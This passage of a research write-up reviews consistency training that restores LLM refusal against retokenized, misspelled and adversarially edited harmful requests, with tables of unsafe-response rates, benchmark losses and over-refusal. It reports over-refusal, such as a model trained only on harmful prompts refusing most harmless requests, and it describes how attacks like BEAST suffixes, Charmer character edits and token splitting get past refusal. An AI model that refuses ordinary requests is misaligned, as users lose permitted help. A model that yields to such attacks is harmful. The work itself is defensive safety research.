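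Restoring refusal doesn't seem to require a large share of harmful prompts in the training mix. With the activation version, Wolf and colleagues tried mixes in which 10%, 28.6% and 50% of the prompts were harmful. The worst-case rates were 3.5%, 1.5% and 1.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A model trained only on harmful prompts began refusing many ordinary requests, so the harmless prompts are worth including.

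### More prompts or more splits?

New splits of a prompt are easy to generate, but they did not make up for having fewer prompts when Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama. They cut the number of harmful training prompts from 320 to 40 and reduced the harmless ones in proportion. With eight random splits per prompt, the KL version's sampled worst-case rate rose from 2.2% to 6.0%. With 64 splits per prompt, which restored the original total number of splits, the rate was 20.6%.

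Training on more splits thus made things worse. On WildJailbreak requests, the model trained on 64 splits per prompt had a rate of 39.9%, higher than the untrained model's, possibly because the canonical term had less weight in the loss. That term made up a third of the loss in the normal version but only a seventeenth with 64 splits, because the software then trained on the 16 worst splits.

Wolf and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because they used the same weights for the version that matches activations along the response, and its rate on AdvBench stayed between 1.3% and 2.6% however many prompts they removed. They trained each combination only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, for the KL version, collecting more harmful requests would help more than splitting the same ones in more ways.

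### Ordinary fine-tuning can make the problem worse

Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data, which is usually harmless and canonically tokenized. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 this way on a standard set of instructions and answers, its worst-case rate rose from 40.0% to 50.0%, and its rate for sampled responses rose from 45.8% to 53.7%. They compare this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns something new.

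Splitting the prompts during the same training prevented the increase. The rate was 41.0% with shallow splits and 33.0% with deep ones. Even the deep splits brought it only slightly below its starting level. This fits the finding that harmless prompts alone can't restore refusal.

The low-rank adapters in the table come from a cheaper kind of fine-tuning. It leaves the model's original parameters alone and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices:

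new W = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W.

Wolf and colleagues borrowed this setup from Ghosh and Jyothi, who had used 30 copies of each science question to improve accuracy on split text. The worst-case rate was 49.0% with 30 identical canonical copies of each prompt. It fell to 20.0% with copies spread across length ratios and to 12.0% with copies drawn uniformly from all tokenizations. Ghosh and Jyothi had found the opposite order for task accuracy. The uniform draws were also deeper, so we can't tell whether uniform sampling or greater depth helped.

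Adapters therefore provide a good deal of protection without changing the original parameters. They did worse than full consistency training, but the budgets differed, so this doesn't show that adapters are less suitable.

It is also unclear why the canonical adapter run did worse than the original model. Wolf and colleagues list it in one place among runs that used the model's own responses, and in another among runs that used a dataset's answers. The result would support their suggestion that a dataset's answers erode refusal if the run used such answers, but would count against it if the run used the model's own responses, because the other self-training run on canonical prompts didn't raise the rate.

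### The refusal signal after training

Before training, the refusal probe detected 31.7% of harmful prompts in their worst-case tokenizations. Wolf and colleagues applied the same probe to the trained models without refitting it, and again ran a separate search for tokenizations against each model.

| Training | Harmful prompts detected, worst case |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7% |
| Consistency, KL, harmless prompts only | 33.3% |
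| Consistency, cross-entropy | 79.4% |
| Consistency, KL | 92.1% |
| Consistency, activations | 98.4% |

The probe was fitted before any of this training, so the signal must have returned to roughly its original place. The models learned to produce the old signal from unfamiliar tokens and didn't need a new way to represent that a request should be refused. This fits the earlier experiment, in which adding the refusal direction by hand made the model refuse most split requests without this training.

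The 98.4% is the least informative of these results, because activation training directly pushes the hidden states that the probe reads towards their canonical values. The cross-entropy and KL versions also restored most of the signal, even though they only train the model's output. Harmless training changed the result by one prompt out of 63, consistent with its small effect on behaviour.

But refusal doesn't depend entirely on what this probe measures. After cross-entropy training, the probe missed about a fifth of the harmful prompts, but the model gave unsafe responses to only 4.5% of the 200 test requests. (This run trained on all nine tokenizations, so its rate differs slightly from the one given earlier.) The model may sometimes refuse because of a signal that is below the probe's threshold or that the probe doesn't detect.

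### Does safety have to be part of pretraining?

Geh and colleagues suggested that a full solution might require building safety into pretraining, because safety training uses too little data for its effects to carry over to other tokenizations. Wolf and colleagues' results show that a small amount of data can have a large effect if it includes retokenized prompts. The model's updates used only about 3,100 retokenized harmful prompts, two for each of the 1,547 times a harmful request came up. A single request can have far more tokenizations than that, so the model must have generalized to splits it was not trained on.

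The amount of data therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Pretraining has already taught the model to read many unusual splits, and fine-tuning only has to connect that ability to refusal. Geh and colleagues could still be right that a complete solution needs more, since some failures remained on all three models and many remained on requests from a different collection.

We also don't know whether the restored refusals would last. Fine-tuning on harmless canonical data made the original OLMo-2 more vulnerable, and Wolf and colleagues didn't test whether it would do the same to a model after consistency training. Research on pretraining gives some reason to think that safety training would be more durable if it came earlier. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on text they had made safer. They rewrote harmful web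 pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and added educational texts about ethics.

After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems, which raised the unsafe-response rate to 38.8% for a model with standard pretraining but only to 20.0% for one pretrained on the safer text. The rate was 8.4% with the full method, which also marked harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

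Maini and colleagues also found that removing harmful text alone doesn't help. A model pretrained only on the safest pages had a rate of 43.8%, higher than the model with standard pretraining. They think its training data contained too little harmful content for it to learn how to respond to such content. The harmless-only consistency training failed in a similar way, though the experiments are very different.

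The timing of safety data may also matter. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same kinds of safety data at the start of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of it. When the data was introduced earlier, a linear probe on the finished model could separate safe from harmful text more easily. A clearer separation might survive retokenization better, but it doesn't guarantee more refusals. With ordinary text generation, the timing didn't noticeably change how well the models resisted adversarial suffixes.

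None of these experiments used retokenized prompts, and no published study of safety in pretraining appears to have used them. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), for example, added safety data to the last part of pretraining and tested refusal on AdvBench, XSTest and another standard prompt set.

Pretraining on safer text might not be enough if all of that text is canonically tokenized. The model would see many more refusals, but only in response to canonical tokens. It might generalize to other tokenizations, as it does with word meanings, or it might keep the same weakness. The spelling experiments by Steger and colleagues suggest that the refusal examples themselves would need to be split into non-canonical tokens.

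Researchers could test the proposal without pretraining a new model, because Maini and colleagues have released theirs. They could compare it with an ordinary model of the same size on retokenized harmful requests to see whether safety in pretraining carries over to other tokenizations by itself.

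## What does this training cost, and does it protect against anything else?

Consistency training on split prompts reduces OLMo-2-7B's accuracy only slightly, but some versions of it badly damage smaller models. The trained models also refuse misspelled harmful requests. Their resistance to attacks that search for harmful changes to the text depends on the training method, and some do worse than they did before training.

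### The cost in accuracy

Wolf and colleagues tested the trained models on three standard benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K has school maths problems that the model solves in writing. IFEval checks whether responses follow instructions about their form, such as a minimum length. The table gives the original OLMo-2's accuracy, then the change in percentage points after each kind of training.

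| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 59.7% | 82.3% | 68.2% |
| Self-training on canonical prompts only | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| Consistency, cross-entropy | −0.6 | −6.4 | −5.9 |
| Consistency, KL divergence | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Consistency, activations | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Consistency, activations along the response too | −1.2 | −4.5 | −10.5 |
| Supervised training on split prompts | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |
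| StochasTok on prompts and answers | −9.4 | −17.3 | −17.6 |

The margins of error are under one point for MMLU, about two for GSM8K and about four for IFEval. The self-training run used no unusually tokenized prompts, but its scores fell about as much as those of the cross-entropy and KL versions. So much of the drop in those two versions seems to come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the unusual tokenizations.

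Supervised training restored refusal about as well as the consistency methods, but it lost more than any of them on all three benchmarks. Most of the extra loss probably comes from training on a dataset's answers to harmless prompts. A cross-entropy run also trained on all nine tokenizations of each prompt and differed only in using the model's own answers to harmless prompts. It lost 1.1, 1.5 and 5.4 points.

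Irpan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist sycophancy. Training on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, lowered Gemini's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training on Gemini's own answers lowered it only to 89.1%.

Training on the model's own answers can still come with a large loss, though. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reports a 28-point drop on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, after consistency training on answers generated once in advance. The paper's alternative has the model respond during training and corrects those responses using the model's own predictions for the contrasting prompt. This largely avoided such losses, but the experiments covered sycophancy, jailbreaks and missing safety warnings, not retokenization.

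StochasTok lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores the most, even though it protected OLMo-2 less than the other methods that split prompts. Sims and colleagues found no loss on standard benchmarks when they used it in pretraining. Steger and colleagues found a small loss with heavier splitting. Accuracy fell from 31.6% to 29.6% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a text. Wolf and colleagues instead applied StochasTok to a finished chat model, which then had to relearn how to generate text.

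### Larger losses on smaller models

The same training cost the two smaller models more, especially on IFEval. The table again shows changes in percentage points.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B: MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | gemma-3-4b: MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 57.5% | 75.9% | 69.3% | 53.2% | 74.5% | 73.0% |
| Consistency, KL divergence | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
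| Consistency, activations | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
| Consistency, activations along the response too | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |
| StochasTok on prompts and answers | −6.8 | −25.7 | −32.2 | +0.4 | −53.9 | −39.7 |

Matching activations only at the end of the prompt left Llama with 28.2% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. But it lost only 2.4 points on GSM8K, so it could still solve maths problems in writing. Most of Gemma's loss, by contrast, was in written answers. Wolf and colleagues don't explain the difference.

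Also matching activations along the response avoided most of the damage. One likely reason is that the simpler version trains a single position and doesn't constrain what the model writes afterwards. On the smaller models, the simpler version achieved low unsafe-response rates but damaged the models heavily, so the version that covers the response looks like the better choice for them.

StochasTok left gemma's MMLU score unchanged but lowered its GSM8K score by 53.9 points. This fits the explanation that splitting the answers mainly harms a model's writing, since MMLU only requires the model to choose an option. In the FragToken experiments, which also split the answers, nearly all of the loss was in school maths too.

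### Refusing harmless requests

On average, consistency training hardly changed how often OLMo-2 refused the safe XSTest prompts. The original model refused 6.5% of them, and the average over three training runs was 6.8% with the KL version and 6.4% with the activation version, although the rate could double or triple from one run to another. After supervised training, the model refused 23.5% in the main run but 9.2% and 11.0% in two others, so the typical effect of supervised training is probably smaller than in the main run.

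Training on harmful prompts alone increased refusals of harmless requests much more. That model refused 46.5% of ordinary harmless instructions (the original refused 3.0%) and 61.4% of the safe XSTest prompts. Its training data had no examples of answering harmless requests, so training would have done little to discourage it from refusing nearly everything.

Every kind of training made Llama refuse more of the safe XSTest prompts. The refusal rate rose from 6% to 11% when training matched activations at the end of the prompt, 18% when it matched them along the response, 19% with KL and 27% with StochasTok. The increase to 11% could be due to chance. None of the consistency-trained Llama models refused any ordinary instructions, so their extra refusals seem limited to requests that resemble harmful ones. On gemma, StochasTok raised the rate from 7% to 25%, while the rate with the consistency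 methods was 3% or 4%.

The gemma model trained on activations at the end of the prompt refused only 3% of the safe prompts, but that figure is misleading because 29% of its responses were degenerate. The refusal detector doesn't count degenerate responses as refusals, even though such text doesn't help the user either.

The program also missed more refusals in the models with the lowest reported rates, at least on misspelled prompts, so it may exaggerate the differences between models. Using a language model as the judge doesn't fully solve this problem. When Irpan and colleagues checked their Gemini judge by hand on responses chosen to be difficult, they agreed with it 91% of the time on whether a response was unsafe, but only 79% of the time on whether it refused a harmless request.

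In the researchers' own tests, consistency training could make a model refuse considerably more harmless requests. After Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on outputs to resist jailbreaks, it answered 77.9% of safe XSTest prompts, down from 89.5%. On harmless WildJailbreak prompts written to look like jailbreaks, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The training examples contained only harmful requests, and the researchers expect that adding harmless ones would help.

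All of these rates are for canonical prompts, so they don't show whether the trained models refuse harmless requests just because the split is unusual. KL training brought the hidden states for split harmless prompts much closer to their canonical values, which suggests that such refusals aren't a big problem. Sending the XSTest prompts in random tokenizations would test this directly.

### Misspelled requests

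Training on split prompts also protected OLMo-2 against random typos, which it had not seen in training. Wolf and colleagues repeated the earlier test with eight typos per request on the trained models:

| Training | Unsafe responses, no typos | Unsafe responses, eight typos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 19.5% |
| Consistency, KL, harmless prompts only | not reported | 26.5% |
| Consistency, KL | not reported | 0.0% |
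| Consistency, activations | not reported | 1.0% |

As with retokenization, the protection depended on including harmful prompts in the training data. Training on harmless prompts alone may have made the model slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance.

The KL model didn't achieve this by refusing every misspelled prompt. It refused misspelled harmless instructions as often as the original model did, but refused misspelled XSTest prompts 6.4 percentage points more often. Typos changed the wording of answers to harmless prompts by about the same amount in trained and untrained models. The training seems to have made refusal robust to typos without making the model's other behaviour more robust to them.

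Wolf and colleagues also checked whether the training made the model less sensitive to single splits in other kinds of text. KL training reduced median sensitivity by 73% on instructions like those used in training, but by only 34% to 41% on Wikipedia prose, code and school arithmetic.

Steger and colleagues pretrained a small model with StochasTok and got mixed results on TokSuite, a collection of tasks that are sensitive to tokenization. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 41.5% on text with keyboard errors but fell from 37.8% to 27.0% on abbreviations. Overall accuracy fell slightly. Judging by the scores, the keyboard-error and abbreviation subsets have only about 40 questions each, so the change in each amounts to four or five answers.

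### Attacks that change the text

Random typos are much easier for a model to resist than changes chosen to make it fail. Wolf and colleagues tested two attacks that search for such changes separately against each model. BEAST adds a string to the end of a harmful request, and Charmer replaces characters within it. The table shows the share of requests that got an unsafe response.

| Training | OLMo-2: added string | OLMo-2: changed characters | Llama: added string | Llama: changed characters | gemma: added string | gemma: changed characters |
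|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 50.0% | 41.0% | 48.0% | 46.5% | 8.5% |
| StochasTok | 40.0% | 58.5% | 26.5% | 20.0% | 48.0% | 7.5% |
| Consistency, KL | 81.6% | 41.6% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% |
| Consistency, activations | 45.5% | 46.7% | 17.0% | 36.5% | 24.5% | 15.5% |
| Consistency, activations along the response too | 74.5% | 36.5% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 76.0% | 2.5% |

The KL version nearly eliminated failures from random typos on OLMo-2, but its failure rate was still 41.6% when the character changes were chosen rather than random, not far below the original 50.0%. Testing only random typos can make a model look safe against misspellings when it isn't, just as testing random splits reveals less than testing worst-case ones.

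Added strings gave the most uneven results. Every kind of training helped Llama, but the KL version and matching activations along the response both made OLMo-2 and gemma considerably more vulnerable. Only matching activations at the end of the prompt lowered the rate on all three models. This surprised Wolf and colleagues, because matching outputs had generally done better in earlier research, including the jailbreak experiments by Irpan and colleagues.

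But the improvement on gemma is doubtful, because 41% of the model's responses under this attack were degenerate and Wolf and colleagues counted them as safe. With Llama Guard's original labels, the rate of unsafe responses would be 64.0% instead of 24.5%, higher than the untrained model's. Counting meaningless text as safe is reasonable, since it contains no harmful help, but a model that produces so much of it hasn't learned to refuse.

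Judge errors can affect these comparisons in other ways too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found from 6,442 human-labelled responses that automated judges overestimate how often attacks succeed, partly because attacks can produce distorted text. By contrast, *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different writing style raised a judge's miss rate for harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. Fine-tuning can change a model's style, so the same judge may be more accurate for some trained models than for others.

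The training helped more consistently when another attack relied partly on retokenization. Wolf and colleagues placed harmful requests inside misleading text. The original OLMo-2 gave unsafe responses to these prompts 12.0% of the time with canonical tokens and 68.0% with worst-case tokenizations. These rates were 16.0% and 23.7% after KL training, and 6.3% and 12.0% after activation training at the end of the prompt. Both kinds of training removed most of the increase from retokenization, but KL training didn't protect against the misleading text itself.

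*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also found that transfer depends on what the training matches. Matching outputs on jailbreak prompts reduced sycophancy as well. In another test, users repeatedly rejected a model's answers until its replies resembled frustration. Matching outputs nearly eliminated this behaviour, while all three methods that matched internal activity made it worse.

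### Choosing which tokenizations to train on

The consistency loss used so far gives equal weight to the two worst of eight random tokenizations and ignores the rest. Wolf and colleagues compared this with three other ways of emphasising bad cases, using KL training on Llama. If dᵢ is the mismatch for tokenization i, two of them set its weight as follows:

- Exponential: wᵢ is proportional to exp(dᵢ / τ), so every tokenization counts, but worse ones count more.
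- Chi-square: wᵢ is proportional to dᵢ − λ when dᵢ is above λ, and is zero otherwise.

The researchers chose τ and λ for each prompt so that the weights were as uneven overall as those of the original method. In the earlier example, the eight mismatches were 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.4. This requires τ to be about 0.4 and λ about 1.16, which gives these weights:

| Method | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | Other five together |
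|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two worst | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Chi-square | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 |

The remaining method, a running threshold, trains on tokenizations whose mismatch exceeds their prompt's average by a margin. It adjusts that margin during training so that, on average, two of the eight tokenizations qualify.

All four methods reduced failures under worst-case tokenizations to 0.5% or less, but they differed elsewhere:

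| Method | Added string | Changed characters | Safe XSTest prompts refused | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two worst | 22.5% | 17.0% | 19% | 47.7% |
| Running threshold | 23.5% | 3.0% | 14% | 49.5% |
| Exponential | 15.5% | 8.0% | 10% | 53.0% |
| Chi-square | 22.0% | 18.5% | 8% | 55.3% |

The chi-square method kept the most accuracy on all three benchmarks, but, like the exponential method, it computes updates for nine versions of each prompt instead of three. The running threshold needs no more updates than the original method and did far better against changed characters. Each result comes from one training run, so the ranking is uncertain, but the original method was not the best against any of the other attacks.

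### Can extra tokenizations replace extra prompts?

In the KL results for Llama described earlier, extra splits didn't make up for missing prompts. The full results also cover activation training, using the version that includes the response. The table shows unsafe responses to worst-case versions of WildJailbreak requests and the change in maths accuracy on GSM8K.

| Harmful prompts | Splits per prompt | KL: unsafe | KL: GSM8K | Activations: unsafe | Activations: GSM8K |
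|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 8 | 16.1% | −7.5 | 9.5% | −2.4 |
| 160 | 8 | 25.3% | −6.7 | 5.6% | −4.5 |
| 160 | 16 | 20.1% | −7.3 | 8.6% | −5.0 |
| 80 | 8 | 20.6% | −21.9 | 6.2% | −8.0 |
| 80 | 32 | 21.8% | −33.8 | 2.8% | −8.1 |
| 40 | 8 | 17.8% | −15.9 | 10.4% | −3.9 |
| 40 | 64 | 39.9% | −25.9 | 5.6% | −5.6 |

With KL training on 80 or 40 prompts, the extra splits lowered maths accuracy further. With activation training, the number of prompts had little effect on safety, and accuracy never fell by more than about eight points.

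The KL runs with few prompts failed even though they had learned the training task. On AdvBench requests that the models had not trained on, every run brought the predictions for randomly split prompts close to those for the canonical split. The average divergence was at most 0.015, less than a tenth of the untrained model's. The runs differed in how well they performed on worst-case splits, unfamiliar requests and unrelated tasks.

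Wolf and colleagues suggest an explanation based on what each loss measures. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ × variance of the changes in score

with each token weighted by its probability. If all the scores rise by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same, so the KL loss ignores the change. The activation loss counts every change in the hidden state, whether or not it affects the output.

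KL training therefore concentrates on the parts of the hidden state that determine what the model writes, and other tasks also depend on those parts. Fitting a few prompts very closely could disturb them, while activation training spreads its corrections more widely. Wolf and colleagues have not tested this explanation.

The runs with fewer prompts also used fewer prompts for each update, down from eight to one, which makes the updates noisier. This can't fully explain the lost accuracy, because the activation runs used the same schedule and lost much less. The experiment covers one model with one training run per condition, and the KL version lost more accuracy with 80 prompts than with 40, so the individual figures are probably quite noisy. The difference between the KL and activation versions is more reliable, since it appears in all six runs with fewer prompts.
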